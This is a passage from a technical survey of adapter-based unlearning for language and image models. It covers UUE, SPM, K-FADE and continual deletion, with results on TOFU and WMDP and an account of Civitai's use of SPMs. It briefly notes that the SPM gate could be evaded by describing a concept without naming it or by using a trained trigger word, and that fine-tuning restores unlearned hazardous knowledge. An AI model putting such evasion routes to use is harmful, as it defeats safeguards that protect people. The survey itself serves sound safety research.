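The sine makes the adapter harder to distribute. The file holds only the thin matrices B and A, but sin(ωBA) is no longer a product of thin matrices, so a server has to build the full matrix instead of shrinking x to four numbers and expanding them again. For one feed-forward matrix in Llama-2-7B, that turns 60,416 stored numbers into 45 million. Standard LoRA software could load the file but would compute BAx, the wrong update. The user would need special code, or the developer would have to merge the update into the model and lose the separate file.

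### Bounding the loss instead

A developer can avoid these packaging problems by leaving the adapter as it is and changing the loss. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, minimises

−c × tanh(L/c),

where L is the usual loss on the forget set and c is a constant. While L is small, this is close to −L, which is plain gradient ascent. As L grows, the expression levels off at −c. At L = 3c, the gradient is about 1 per cent of its usual strength, so training stops pushing on text the model already finds very unlikely.

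LoKU uses an inverted hinge loss, which lowers the probability of the correct token and raises that of the next most likely one. Both are probabilities, so neither can grow without limit. *ALTER* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of loss with a different adapter, in which several B matrices share one A. Each B handles part of the forget set, and a small trained router chooses among the B matrices for every token. The base model stays frozen, but a user needs the router as well as the matrices.

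### Training on substitute answers

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LUNE*, avoid ascent altogether. Their method trains an adapter, in the ordinary direction, to give a different answer to each question in the forget set. For "What is the capital of France?", the training answer might be that the capital is Lyon, or only that it is not Paris. The loss is

−log P(substitute answer | question),

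which can't fall below zero and whose gradient fades as the model learns the substitute. Liu and colleagues describe this as reducing the probability of undesired responses, but the formula raises the probability of the substitutes. The original answer becomes less likely only because the two compete.

The method uses no retain set. A language model writes the substitutes, and a filter discards vague ones and any that repeat the original fact. More direct substitutes worked better. On RWKU, the benchmark about prominent people, plain contradictions removed the target answer from 88.5 per cent of replies. Hedged statements, such as one that Paris may not always be considered the capital, removed it from 78.0 per cent, and loosely related ones from 65.3 per cent.

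On TOFU with Mistral-7B, the model no longer gave the target answer in 89.0 per cent of cases and kept 94.4 per cent of its general performance. With gradient ascent, the figures were 69.5 and 87.2 per cent. When Liu and colleagues reworded the questions to draw the answer out indirectly, the model did not give it in 80.8 per cent of cases.

These scores count any reply without the target answer as a success, even a confident falsehood. A retrained model wouldn't confidently give a false answer about someone it had never read about, or at least wouldn't give the same one each time. One example in *LUNE* replaces the statement that Alice works at Microsoft with one that she works at Google, and a real person might not prefer the replacement. Liu and colleagues don't report TOFU's forget quality, so their results can't be compared directly with those of Garg and colleagues.

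### UUE: editing activations under a constraint

With all of these losses, the developer protects the retain set, if at all, by training on it, which doesn't guarantee that the adapter will preserve the model's behavior on that data. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* introduces UUE (Untargeted Unlearning via Null-space-guided Editing), which instead protects the retain set by limiting how training can change U, a matrix inserted after selected feed-forward networks.

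The developer runs the retain set through the model and records the network's output for every token, a vector of d numbers called an activation. These vectors form the columns of a matrix H_R, and the forget set gives H_F in the same way. If training changes U by E, it changes the retained activations by E·H_R. The developer wants E·H_R to be close to zero and E·H_F to be large.

Making it exactly zero is usually impossible, because there are more retained tokens than dimensions and together their activations touch nearly every direction. But they touch some directions only faintly. To find those, the developer computes the d × d matrix H_R·H_Rᵀ and its eigenvectors w₁, …, w_d. The eigenvalue vᵢ is the sum, over all retained tokens, of the squared component of the activation along wᵢ. The developer keeps the directions whose eigenvalue is below a threshold γ and forms the projection matrix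 N, which removes from any vector everything outside them. UUE allows only updates that satisfy E = EN. For such an update,

‖E·H_R‖² = Σ vᵢ‖E·wᵢ‖² ≤ γ‖E‖²,

where the sum runs over the kept directions. With the paper's setting of γ = 0.01, the total change to the retained activations is at most a tenth of the size of E.

For example, suppose activations have two numbers, and the retain set consists of (10, 0.05) and (8, −0.05). The eigenvalues are about 164 and 0.005, so only the second direction passes, and it lies almost exactly along the second number. A forget-set activation of (9, 3) has a second number of 3, so a permitted update changes it about 60 times as much as it changes a retained activation. If the forget-set activation were (9, 0), permitted updates would barely affect it. The method depends on forget-set activations having large components in directions where retain-set activations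 are near zero.

The developer then needs a destination for the forget-set activations. For each activation h, a short optimisation looks for a small vector δ that makes the original answer more likely when added to h. The sum a = h + δ is an activation from which the model would be surer of the answer. UUE trains U to send h to the opposite point, −a. Pushing h away from a as far as possible would bring back the problem of gradient ascent, because there is no farthest point. With A_F as the matrix of all the vectors a, the task is to minimise

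‖(U + E)H_F + A_F‖² + λ‖E‖²

over the permitted updates, where λ penalises large changes. This is a least-squares problem with a formula for its solution:

E = −(U·H_F + A_F)·H_Fᵀ·N·(H_F·H_Fᵀ·N + λI)⁻¹.

In the example, using only the second number with δ = 0.5 and λ = 1 gives h = 3, a = 3.5 and U = 1, so E = −(3 + 3.5) × 3 / (9 + 1) = −1.95. The forget-set activation changes from 3 to −2.85, most of the way to −3.5, while the retained activation changes only from 0.05 to about −0.05.

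The point −a is useful because it is finite and far from the answer, but nothing in the derivation suggests that a retrained model would have activations near it. Some replies show the effect. When asked where one fictitious author was born, the edited Phi-1.5B replied, "I can't reliably the birthplace." The researchers acknowledge that several replies are incomplete or incoherent.

### UUE-L, the low-rank version

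UUE's update is a full d × d matrix. UUE-L restricts it to

E = QPN,

where Q is d × r and P is r × d. Q starts at zero and P at random values, as in LoRA, and gradient descent updates them in turn on the same least-squares objective. Multiplying P by N gives another r × d matrix, so the developer can store that product and doesn't need to ship N. For Llama-2-7B, the researchers edited seven layers at rank 32. At two bytes per number, that comes to about 3.7 megabytes, compared with 235 megabytes for UUE.

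The result also converts into an ordinary LoRA adapter. In Llama-2, the feed-forward network ends by multiplying some vector g by a matrix W_out, so h = W_out·g. Applying I + QPN to h gives

W_out·g + Q(PN·W_out)g,

which is the LoRA formula with B = Q and A = PN·W_out. Standard software could then load the file, though it would be almost twice as large, because the inner dimension of the feed-forward network exceeds d. The two forms agree only on the base model. On a descendant with a different W_out, they give slightly different results.

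The table gives the results for Llama-2-7B on TOFU.

| Forget set | Model | Forget quality | Model utility | ROUGE on forget set | ROUGE on retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Original | 0.0005 | 0.627 | 0.952 | 0.982 |
| 1% | Retrained | 1 | 0.581 | 0.397 | 0.989 |
| 1% | UUE | 0.027 | 0.614 | 0.456 | 0.911 |
| 1% | UUE-L | 0.020 | 0.615 | 0.449 | 0.922 |
| 5% | Original | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.634 | 0.973 | 0.982 |
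| 5% | Retrained | 1 | 0.561 | 0.398 | 0.980 |
| 5% | UUE | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.579 | 0.482 | 0.889 |
| 5% | UUE-L | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.587 | 0.503 | 0.884 |

On the 1 per cent split, UUE-L's answers overlap with the deleted ones almost as little as the retrained model's do, and utility hardly falls. But its forget quality of 0.020 is below 0.05, so the test distinguishes the two models even with only 40 questions, and it does so easily on the 5 per cent split. Although UUE-L's wording differs from the deleted answers, its output probabilities don't resemble those of a model that was never trained on the data.

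UUE and UUE-L still score higher on forget quality than every other method in the paper's comparison, but the other methods may not have been trained as well as they could be. The paper reports a forget quality of about 10⁻¹⁰ for ME+GD on Phi-1.5B with 5 per cent of the authors to forget. Garg and colleagues report 0.79 for ME+GD through LoRA on the same model with 10 per cent, which is normally harder. A difference that large must come mostly from how the two teams trained the method, so any ranking across these papers is unreliable.

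### Dangerous knowledge and the cost to neighbouring subjects

TOFU's facts are invented and have few connections to anything else. Hazardous biology and computer security overlap with much legitimate science, so they are a harder test of the projection. The next table shows accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25 per cent, and on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam from which the researchers chose subjects close to biology and security.

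| Model | Version | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Original | 64.5% | 44.5% | 60.8% |
| Zephyr-7B | UUE | 37.0% | 33.8% | 48.7% |
| Zephyr-7B | UUE-L | 35.8% | 33.1% | 49.3% |
| Phi-1.5B | Original | 53.3% | 33.4% | 43.9% |
| Phi-1.5B | UUE-L | 41.8% | 29.3% | 41.3% |
| Yi-34B | Original | 75.3% | 49.7% | 72.6% |
| Yi-34B | UUE | 45.2% | 27.4% | 71.0% |

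On Zephyr-7B, UUE-L removed much of the hazardous knowledge but lowered the model's MMLU score by 11.5 points. The researchers didn't test UUE-L on Yi-34B, which lost only 1.6 points and kept more of the biology.

The bound on E·H_R covers only the activations that the developer collected. For WMDP, the retain set was WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Ronchetti argues that general text protects general abilities but not legitimate knowledge close to the dangerous subject. His method projects LoRA updates in much the same way, but away from the activations of harmless questions from the same field that are matched to the hazardous ones. Across four models, he found that the directions holding 95 per cent of the harmless activations' energy filled an average of only 8 per cent of the dimensions in the attention output matrices of the last quarter of the layers, which leaves most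 of the dimensions there free for forgetting.

Ronchetti's projected adapters reduced the rate at which Qwen3.5-4B complied with hazardous requests from 22.5 to 3.9 per cent, with no loss on the matched harmless questions. On Gemma-3-4B, the rate fell only from 30.6 to 23.3 per cent. Protecting neighbouring knowledge may leave too little to edit in some models. Ronchetti merges the adapter into the weights, but a developer could ship it separately, because BAP, where P is his projection, has the same low rank as BA.

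Results for rival methods again vary widely between papers. The WMDP benchmark came with an unlearning method, RMU, which pushes the activations of hazardous text towards random vectors. After RMU, Zephyr-7B scored 40.9 per cent on biology and 42.4 per cent on MMLU in the comparison with UUE, but 30.2 and 57.8 per cent in Chen and colleagues' tests. Chen and colleagues used the full MMLU exam, which may explain part of the MMLU gap but doesn't explain the biology gap. Their own method reduced the model's scores to 24.4 per cent on biology and 24.0 on cybersecurity, about the level of guessing, and reduced MMLU from 58.5 to 56.4. An ordinary rank-8 LoRA adapter in the same experiment reduced MMLU to 37.4.

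### Choosing the layers and the rank

The choice of layers to edit matters more than most other settings. On the 1 per cent split of TOFU, UUE edited six consecutive layers of Phi-1.5B at three depths. Editing layers 10 to 15 reduced ROUGE on the forget set from 0.953 to 0.318 and left it at 0.923 on the retain set. Editing layers 1 to 6 reduced ROUGE on the retain set to 0.672, probably because every later layer builds on the altered activations. Editing layers 18 to 23 did little harm but left ROUGE on the forget set at 0.655.

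The threshold γ had a smaller effect. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 allowed edits in more directions, but forgetting didn't improve and utility fell from 0.520 to 0.504. Removing the projection altogether lowered both utility and forget quality. Because the threshold applies to a sum over all retained tokens, a developer who doubles the retain set would need to adjust it.

The researchers did not test UUE-L at different ranks, but Liu and colleagues tested LUNE at ranks from 2 to 32. Forgetting and general performance both improved up to rank 16 and then levelled off. The pattern was the same for TOFU's invented authors and for RWKU's real people and facts, which suggests that knowledge from pretraining doesn't need a much larger adapter, at least to change the model's answers. Garg and colleagues found that rank had almost no effect between 4 and 32, but the sine function in their method gives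 the update a high rank whatever the size of B and A. SPM, an adapter for image generators, works at rank one.

A lower rank mainly saves storage and hardly shortens training. In UUE, calculating the update took 5.5 per cent of the running time, and most of the rest was spent collecting retain-set activations and searching for the vectors δ. The low-rank version, UUE-L, also needs both steps, so it was only slightly faster. The smaller file is still useful because every user has to download the adapter, while the developer trains it only once per base model.

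## Attaching one adapter to many models that share a base

A developer trains a forgetting adapter against the weights W of the base model. The owner of a descendant holds different weights, W + D, where D stands for everything that fine-tuning, blending or rounding has changed. Attaching the adapter to the descendant gives

W + D + BA.

B and A were trained without D, so this sum isn't guaranteed to forget what W + BA forgets. Four premises have to hold for it to do so, and each one fails for some descendants.

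### When the sum should work

The matrices must have the same shapes. Fine-tunes and blends almost always keep their parent's shapes, but successive generations of a model family often don't. Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators, changed the size of several matrices between versions 1, 2 and XL, so an adapter for version 1.4 doesn't fit XL. A mismatch does little harm, because the software usually stops with an error.

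The two models must also use the same internal coordinates. The order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary, because swapping two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the function the network computes. Suppose neuron 1 of the base responds to a particular author and the adapter's matrix A picks out neuron 1. In a second model with the same architecture, trained from scratch with a different random seed, neuron 700 might respond to that author instead, or the response might be spread over many neurons. The adapter would load without an error and interfere with whatever neuron 1 does there. Fine-tuning normally preserves the coordinates, because it starts from the base's neurons and moves each weight a little. Model hubs often list adapters under the wrong version of a base, and these adapters may or may not meet this requirement.

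The forgotten topic must also produce similar activations in both models. Every earlier layer of the descendant has changed too, so the adapted layer receives x′ instead of x, and the adapter contributes BAx′. In a rank-one adapter, A is a single row a, so the adapter contributes a fixed vector scaled by a·x′. If questions about the author give a·x = 3 in the base but a·x′ = 1 in the descendant, the descendant gets a third of the intended correction. A long fine-tuning run in another language could plausibly cause this.

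Preserving the descendant's other abilities also depends on its activations resembling the base model's. UUE, for example, confines its edits to directions that the base model's retain-set activations hardly use. A descendant fine-tuned to read radiology reports might use some of those directions for its new skill, which the adapter would then damage.

Finally, the descendant must have inherited the unwanted knowledge from the base, because an adapter that cancels what W contributes can leave what D contributes intact. If someone fine-tuned the descendant on the forgotten novel, or on court records that name the person who asked for deletion, some of the knowledge is in D, which the adapter's developer had no access to.

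### SPM, a rank-one adapter for Stable Diffusion

Researchers have pursued portability furthest in image generation. In *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2023) designed an adapter called the concept-SemiPermeable Membrane (SPM). Each SPM removes one concept, such as Snoopy or the style of Van Gogh. They trained the SPMs on Stable Diffusion 1.4, intending to use them on other models of the same family.

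Stable Diffusion makes an image by starting from random noise and removing some of it at each of a few dozen steps. At every step, a network takes the noisy image x_t, the step number t and the text prompt c, and predicts the noise, ε(x_t, c, t). SPM changes the linear and convolutional layers of that network to

y = Wx + (v_reg·x) v_sig.

The product v_reg·x is a single number, which training should make large when the unwanted concept is present. The layer adds v_sig, scaled by this number, to its output. This is a LoRA adapter with r = 1, where B is v_sig and A is v_reg written as a row. As in LoRA, training starts with v_sig at zero. Lyu and colleagues also tried ranks of 2, 4 and 8 when removing Mickey Mouse and found no consistent improvement.

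The training loss has two parts. The erasing loss is the squared distance between the adapted model's prediction for the target concept, c_tar, and the fixed goal

ε(c_sur) − η × (ε(c_tar) − ε(c_sur)).

Both predictions in the goal come from the frozen model, and c_sur is a surrogate prompt, usually an empty one. Suppose that for one entry of the image the frozen model predicts 0.6 with "Snoopy" and 0.4 with the empty prompt. With η = 1, the goal is 0.4 − (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.2, so the adapter has to push the prediction below the empty-prompt value, away from the "Snoopy" value. Unlike gradient ascent, this gives training a reachable goal.

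The anchoring loss preserves other concepts by penalising differences between the adapted and frozen models' predictions for sampled text encodings. The probability of sampling an encoding is proportional to (1 − |s|)^α, where s is its cosine similarity to the target. With α = 1, an encoding with a similarity of 0.2 is sampled eight times as often as one with 0.9, so training preserves distant concepts more strongly and lets near-synonyms change along with the target. This requires no images, whereas Selective Amnesia, an earlier method that retrains on generated images, took more than 80 GPU-hours to generate them.

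### The gate

SPM is also a gated adapter, meaning it acts only on inputs judged to concern the forget set. For each prompt, the software multiplies the adapter's contribution by γ, the larger of two scores. The first is the cosine similarity between the concept and the whole prompt, measured by CLIP, a model that places text and images in a shared space. The second is the share of the concept's tokens that occur in the prompt. Lyu and colleagues give the example of a long prompt asking for a swirling night sky in the style of Van Gogh. Its similarity to "Van Gogh" is only 0.46, but both words of the name appear, so γ is 1.

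The gate depends only on the prompt's wording, not on the image being generated. If a user describes a character without naming it, the gate relies only on the similarity score, so the adapter may run at half strength on the prompts someone would write to evade it.

The gate and the anchoring loss make SPM change other concepts much less than its rivals do, but apparently also make it less thorough at removing the target. SPM and ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion), which fine-tunes the generator's own weights, were each used to remove Snoopy from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Measured by CLIP, 20 per cent of the images were closer to the surrogate than to Snoopy with SPM, compared with 78 per cent with ESD. Images of Mickey Mouse, which should have stayed the same, changed by 28 with SPM and 129 with ESD on FID, a measure of the distance between two sets of images.

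With Mickey as the target, CLIP rated the surrogate the better match in 13.5 per cent of cases for the full method and 78.9 per cent with both safeguards removed. Lyu and colleagues argue from sample images that the character disappears either way and that the higher rate comes from changes to the backgrounds. The samples may well support that, but a reader relying on the scores alone would conclude that the safeguards weaken the erasure.

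### Evidence that SPM transfers

Lyu and colleagues tested transfer by loading adapters trained on version 1.4, with no further training, into version 1.5 and three of the most downloaded community models: ChilloutMix, Realistic Vision and DreamShaper 8. In the published samples, the target concept is gone and most of the rest of each picture remains.

These samples are the only evidence for transfer in the main text. The supplement to *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* adds more samples, but it includes no scores for any model that received a transferred adapter and no tests with prompts written to defeat the erasure. For nudity, for example, the researchers report that the adapter reduced exposed body parts by 85.3 per cent on version 1.4, using a benchmark of 4,703 risky prompts, but they show only pictures for ChilloutMix.

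Transfer was sometimes imperfect. An adapter trained to remove cats turned the cat-like characters of community models into humans, who often kept their cat ears. The nudity adapter worked on one prompt in version 1.4 but failed to clothe the figures for the same prompt in DreamShaper until the researchers doubled its strength. This suggests that v_sig still pointed in a useful direction but the correction was too small. Makers of community models often train them on more of the content that a safety adapter should remove, so D adds to what BA has to cancel.

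If models descended from the same base often need different adapter strengths, a single file with a fixed strength won't work for the whole family. Someone would have to test each descendant and adjust the strength, which would offset some of the work saved by sharing one adapter.

A trigger word could also defeat the gate. People who teach an image model a new character often attach it to an invented word. If someone had taught a descendant model Snoopy under such a word, a prompt using that word would share no token with "Snoopy", and its similarity score might be too low for the adapter to have much effect. Lyu and colleagues did not test this case.

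### What one adapter saves

Lyu and colleagues express each method's cost in terms of the number of concepts (c), models (n) and prompts per model (p). Their worked example has 20 concepts, 5 models and 60 prompts. The last column below applies the same formulas to 100 models.

| Method | Preparation and training (GPU-hours) | Time per image (seconds) | Total hours, 5 models | Total hours, 100 models |
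|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.7cn | 3 | 70.25 | 1,405 |
| Concept Ablation | 0.4cn | 3 | 40.25 | 805 |
| SPM | 1.2c | 3 + 0.15c | 24.5 | 34 |

Concept Ablation, like ESD, changes the model's weights. SPM's training time doesn't depend on the number of models, so 20 concepts take 24 hours for one model or a hundred. For one model, SPM is slower than both ESD and Concept Ablation. The paper's headline speed-up of more than 160 times is over Selective Amnesia, which would take about 4,100 hours in the five-model example. SPM takes 39 per cent less time than Concept Ablation in that example.

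The example involves only 300 images, which favors SPM. With 20 adapters loaded, each image takes 6 seconds instead of 3. ESD takes 14 hours to train per model, and SPM's extra 3 seconds per image add up to 14 hours after 16,800 images. SPM therefore loses its time advantage over ESD by the time each model has produced about that many images, however many models share the adapters. With five models, it loses the advantage after about 11,000 images per model. A busy website would pass either figure quickly. Its operator could avoid the delay by merging the adapters into each model's weights, but the gate could then no longer scale them.

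The formulas also leave out checking that the adapter works on each descendant, which would presumably take a careful operator the most time.

### K-FADE: adding an update back after fine-tuning

*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) tests something close to W + D + BA on language models, although its update is not low-rank. The paper's method, K-FADE, looks for the weight change that most raises the loss on the forget set for a given disturbance to the retain set.

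To do this, McKinney and colleagues approximate the disturbance from a small change δ by ½δᵀGδ, where the matrix G measures how strongly the model's outputs on the retain set react to each weight. The best direction is then G⁻¹g, where g is the gradient of the forget-set loss. For example, suppose a model has two weights, g = (1, 1), and G is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. Then G⁻¹g is (0.01, 1), so nearly all the change goes into the second weight, which has much less effect on the retain-set outputs. For a real model, G would be far too large to store, so they approximate it layer by layer with products of much smaller matrices.

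On Zephyr-7B, eight such steps reduced accuracy on WMDP's biology questions from 64.3 to 30.1 per cent and on its cybersecurity questions from 44.7 to 27.7 per cent. The MMLU score fell from 58.4 to 57.2 per cent. On TOFU's 10 per cent split, a single step gave Llama-2-7B a forget quality of 0.85 and a utility of 0.57, compared with a utility of 0.61 for the retrained model.

The re-application test starts from models that K-FADE and two rival methods, RMU and ELM, had already unlearned. McKinney and colleagues fine-tuned each for 200 steps of eight examples. They used one of three datasets: Wikipedia text, harmless biology papers, or a small part of the forget set itself. Nearly all the accuracy on the biology questions came back, though K-FADE held out best against the Wikipedia text. They then applied the stored update to the fine-tuned model:

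W + D + U, where U = W_unlearned − W.

Accuracy fell again, even in the models that had trained on the forget set, and K-FADE's update worked better the second time than RMU's or ELM's. McKinney and colleagues plot these accuracies without listing the values. The plot covers only the hazardous questions, on which a badly damaged model would also score low, so it doesn't show how much general ability the models kept after the second application.

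It is also unclear which model they patched. Their formula describes a descendant fine-tuned from the original base, but in their description of the experiment, the fine-tuning starts from the unlearned model. In the second case the weights already contain U, and adding it again gives W + 2U + D. That would be a useful way to repair a model whose unlearning has worn off, but it differs from patching someone else's fine-tune that never contained U. It would also resemble the DreamShaper case, where the correction worked after the researchers doubled it.

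The result supports the premise about similar activations, at least for mild fine-tuning. Training on 1,600 examples at a low learning rate keeps D small, and many public descendants have been trained for far longer. The result is weaker evidence about inherited knowledge. After such a short run, the knowledge that returned was probably the base model's, so the experiment doesn't show that U can suppress new facts taught to a descendant.

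McKinney and colleagues did not test how much of U a low-rank matrix could reproduce, so the finding may not extend to adapters. U changes the feed-forward matrices of four layers, about 470 million numbers, and takes up roughly 0.94 gigabytes at two bytes each. A rank-16 adapter for the same matrices would take up 4.7 megabytes. K-FADE's side effects were small partly because it could spread its change over every direction that the retain set doesn't use, whereas a rank-16 version could use only 16 directions per matrix.

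McKinney and colleagues propose re-application for a developer who fine-tunes its own model or lets customers fine-tune it through an online service without handing over the weights. In both settings, the developer controls every descendant and can add U without anyone else's permission.

### Who would install it

Whoever holds a descendant model decides whether to load the adapter, and a private user has little reason to. The adapter makes the model worse at something, may slow it down, and benefits only users who want the material gone. Legal duties to notify those who have received the data might change this.

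Companies that run models for other people have stronger reasons, since they answer to journalists, suppliers and payment firms for what their servers produce. One such company is Civitai, a site where people share image models and generate pictures with them. It keeps a public copy of the SPM code, where it says it uses SPMs to stop its generator from producing child sexual abuse material and what it calls toxic mature content.

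Civitai had come under pressure earlier, in December 2023, when 404 Media reported that people were using its generator to make images that might count as child pornography. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* recounts that, the same day, Civitai introduced a learned text input that its generator added automatically to any prompt with a mature theme. This changed the input instead of the layers, but the host attached it to other people's models and gave users no choice, as it would have to do with a forgetting adapter. An archived page from that day showed that Civitai had already applied it to more than 1.4 million images. OctoML, which ran the generator, ended the relationship anyway.

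In April 2024, Civitai announced that it was testing SPMs that remove the concept of children from existing models. That summer it told Thorn, a non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, that it had trained several SPMs on separate concepts, merged them into one and applied the merged SPM to models on its own servers. *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2024), published for Thorn, includes this unverified account and lists three limitations. The SPMs did not protect models that people downloaded and ran themselves. Civitai had not yet protected all the descendants of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on its site, and it was still finding the models that needed protection largely by hand.

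Civitai's practice also differed from Lyu and colleagues' design. The documentation in Civitai's copy of the code warns that loading an SPM as an ordinary LoRA disables the gate and affects other concepts more, so a merged SPM probably ran ungated too. Civitai also supplies separate training set-ups for Stable Diffusion 1.5, XL and Pony Diffusion. The best-known version of Pony is a heavily fine-tuned descendant of XL, so its separate set-up suggests that Civitai did not expect an XL adapter to carry over to it.

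By late 2025, Civitai seems to have stopped using SPMs. Civitai's *From Regex to Real-Time* (2025) describes them as LoRAs that worked "mostly", part of a set of rules that needed engineering work for every new case. It lists the safeguards then in use as text scanning, image classifiers, detection of real people and human review, and SPMs are not among them. According to Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI Progress Reports*, Civitai had begun checking generated images with machine-learning detectors by January 2025.

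Payment companies had a large part in these changes. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* describes one set of bans that followed their demands, and its *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* describes another, which Civitai also attributed to new laws. Civitai writes that it prefers classifiers because it can add new rules faster. When payment processors required new categories of prohibited content in April 2025, the company had the rules running within hours, while its old system would have needed weeks.

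Civitai's experience suggests that a host with a strong reason to install a forgetting adapter may not need it, because the host also controls the prompts and outputs and can filter both. The adapter would matter most on privately run copies, where nobody but the owner can filter prompts or outputs, but the owner has little reason to load it.

Quantised copies, which many private users run, are technically among the easier descendants to patch. They differ from the base only by rounding error (D), so the shapes and coordinates match and the activations should stay close. The software has to keep the adapter BA at higher precision and add its output to the quantised layer's output at runtime. Merging the adapter into the quantised weights is riskier because rounding can erase its changes. If the stored values lie 0.01 apart and the adapter changes a weight from 0.020 to 0.017, rounding returns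 it to 0.02.

The firms and volunteers who make these quantised copies could merge the adapter into the full-precision weights, test the result, then quantise it and check that the correction survives the rounding. Persuading a few large repackagers, such as lmstudio-community, to do this would reach many more users than appealing to each holder of a copy. Their users would get the corrected model without installing anything separately, but only when they next download it.

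## Handling many deletion requests with many adapters

Deletion requests arrive over months and years, and a developer has to honour each new one without undoing the earlier ones. Changing the same weights for every request does cumulative damage. *MLUBench* tests this on LLaVA-7B with four successive requests, each covering 17 to 20 well-known entities such as animals, buildings or film stars. A judge model scored the answers to forget-set questions from 0 to 1, with full marks only for a clear refusal that leaked nothing. On the first group of topics, gradient ascent scored 0.38 after the first request and 0.01 after the fourth, probably because the model had begun to produce gibberish, which earns no marks. The model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 0.44 after the first request to zero after the fourth.

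A developer who keeps the base frozen can avoid this by training a separate adapter for each request, always starting from the original weights. To make the adapters work together in one model, the developer can add them up, combine them into a single new adapter, or load only the ones relevant to each input.

### Adding the adapters together

With n adapters attached, each layer computes

Wx + B₁A₁x + B₂A₂x + … + BₙAₙx.

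Summing the adapters needs no further training, but each one was trained without the others. Each adapter adds a small error on ordinary inputs. With n adapters, the total error grows roughly with the square root of n if the errors point in unrelated directions, and with n if they point the same way. If each error is 2 per cent of the size of the layer's original output Wx, 25 adapters disturb the output by about 10 per cent in the first case and 50 per cent in the second.

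Forgetting adapters may well fall into the worse case, because developers often train them all towards the same behaviour. MLUBench trained five adapters to refuse questions about five groups of topics, then merged them one after another. With all five merged, the model scored 1.00 for forgetting on every group, compared with 0.95 to 1.00 for the single adapters. MLUBench concludes that refusal adapters don't interfere with each other. But this experiment measured only forgetting, and a model that refuses every question would also score 1.00. Refusals spreading beyond their intended topics would also explain why scores rose on the groups where a single adapter had fallen short of 1.00.

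Rahulamathavan, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA*, measured both sides, though on a much smaller model. They trained ResNet-20, an image classifier, on CIFAR-100's 100 classes and deleted up to 30 of them, one at a time. To delete each class, they trained a rank-4 adapter on the last layer to recognise it, then subtracted the adapter.

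To stop the adapters from interfering with each other, the developer trains each one in its own subspace. After each request, a singular value decomposition of the finished update gives the directions of x to which that adapter responds most. The developer removes these directions from a projection matrix P, which starts as the identity. The next adapter receives Px instead of x, so it can't respond to the removed directions. The developer applies P throughout training, so the optimiser searches for the best adapter within the remaining space. Projecting a finished adapter would be simpler but could move it far from its optimum.

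| Requests | Method | Accuracy on retained classes | Accuracy on deleted classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Plain sum | 48.8% | 0.0% |
| 5 | Plain sum at half strength | 56.2% | 5.6% |
| 5 | Separate subspaces | 58.0% | 33.8% |
| 30 | Plain sum | 12.7% | 0.8% |
| 30 | Plain sum at half strength | 35.2% | 10.6% |
| 30 | Separate subspaces | 58.1% | 53.8% |

The original classifier's accuracy was 60.4 per cent. After 30 requests, the plain sum had ruined the model, while the separate subspaces had preserved it mainly by forgetting very little. A classifier retrained without the 30 classes would never predict them, so it would score zero in the last column. The abstract's claim of "strong unlearning efficacy" is hard to reconcile with 53.8 per cent. For five requests, the plain sum at half strength looks like the best choice in the table.

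Limited capacity is part of the problem. The layer has 64 input dimensions and each adapter can use four, so 16 requests could fill it. Around the sixteenth request, the free space stopped shrinking, at about 23 dimensions, and forgetting stalled. A language model's layer with 4,096 dimensions would have room for 256 adapters of rank 16. But forgetting was already weak after five requests, when most of the space was free, so the useful directions seem to run out much sooner than the space. For example, in a layer with two dimensions, if the first request used the first dimension and the next topic has the activation (5, 0.1), the new adapter receives only the 0.1.

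The method guarantees that the adapters respond to different directions, which is weaker than the guarantee of zero interference also stated in the paper. An ordinary input has components along many directions, so several adapters can still act on it at once.

### Fusing several adapters into one

A developer can instead calculate one new layer that imitates each of the old ones on its own forget set. Chen and Yang (2023), in *Unlearn What You Want to Forget*, proposed this for small trained layers, one per request. According to the survey *Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2023), the layers sit after the feed-forward networks. Let Mᵢ be the matrix of the layer trained for request i, and let the rows of Xᵢ be the activations that its forget set produces at that point. The fused matrix M minimises

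Σ ‖XᵢM − XᵢMᵢ‖²,

which is an ordinary linear regression with the solution

M = (Σ XᵢᵀXᵢ)⁻¹ Σ XᵢᵀXᵢMᵢ.

This is a weighted average in which each layer gets the most weight along the directions that its own forget set uses most. If two requests use entirely different directions, the fused layer reproduces both old layers exactly. If they share directions, it averages the two layers along those directions. Suppose the activations are single numbers, and the first layer multiplies them by 0.2 and the second by 0.8. If the squared activations add up to 9 for the first request and 1 for the second, the fused layer multiplies by (9 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8) / 10 = 0.26, which is close to the first layer's 0.2 but far from the second's 0.8.

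The formula doesn't use the retain set, so the fused layer's only protection is whatever the separate layers had on the forget activations. The formula also fails if the forget sets leave some directions unused, because the sum of the XᵢᵀXᵢ then has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the sum's diagonal.

Fusion needs no training, and Chen and Yang point out that the developer can store each XᵀX instead of the deleted data. For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, that is one matrix of about 34 megabytes per request at two bytes per number. The matrix still holds information about the data. For a single-token request, it would reveal the activation up to its sign, and for longer requests it determines the activations up to a rotation.

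There is little independent evidence on this method. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared it with their own method in *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning*. After three successive TOFU requests, the model still answered 80.1 per cent of the forget-set questions correctly, compared with 85.3 per cent before unlearning. On school science questions, it ended up repeating the word "photo". But the paper lists all the rival methods as training the whole language model, so it apparently tested Chen and Yang's training objective without the fusion of small layers.

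### O3: a detector that sets the adapter's strength

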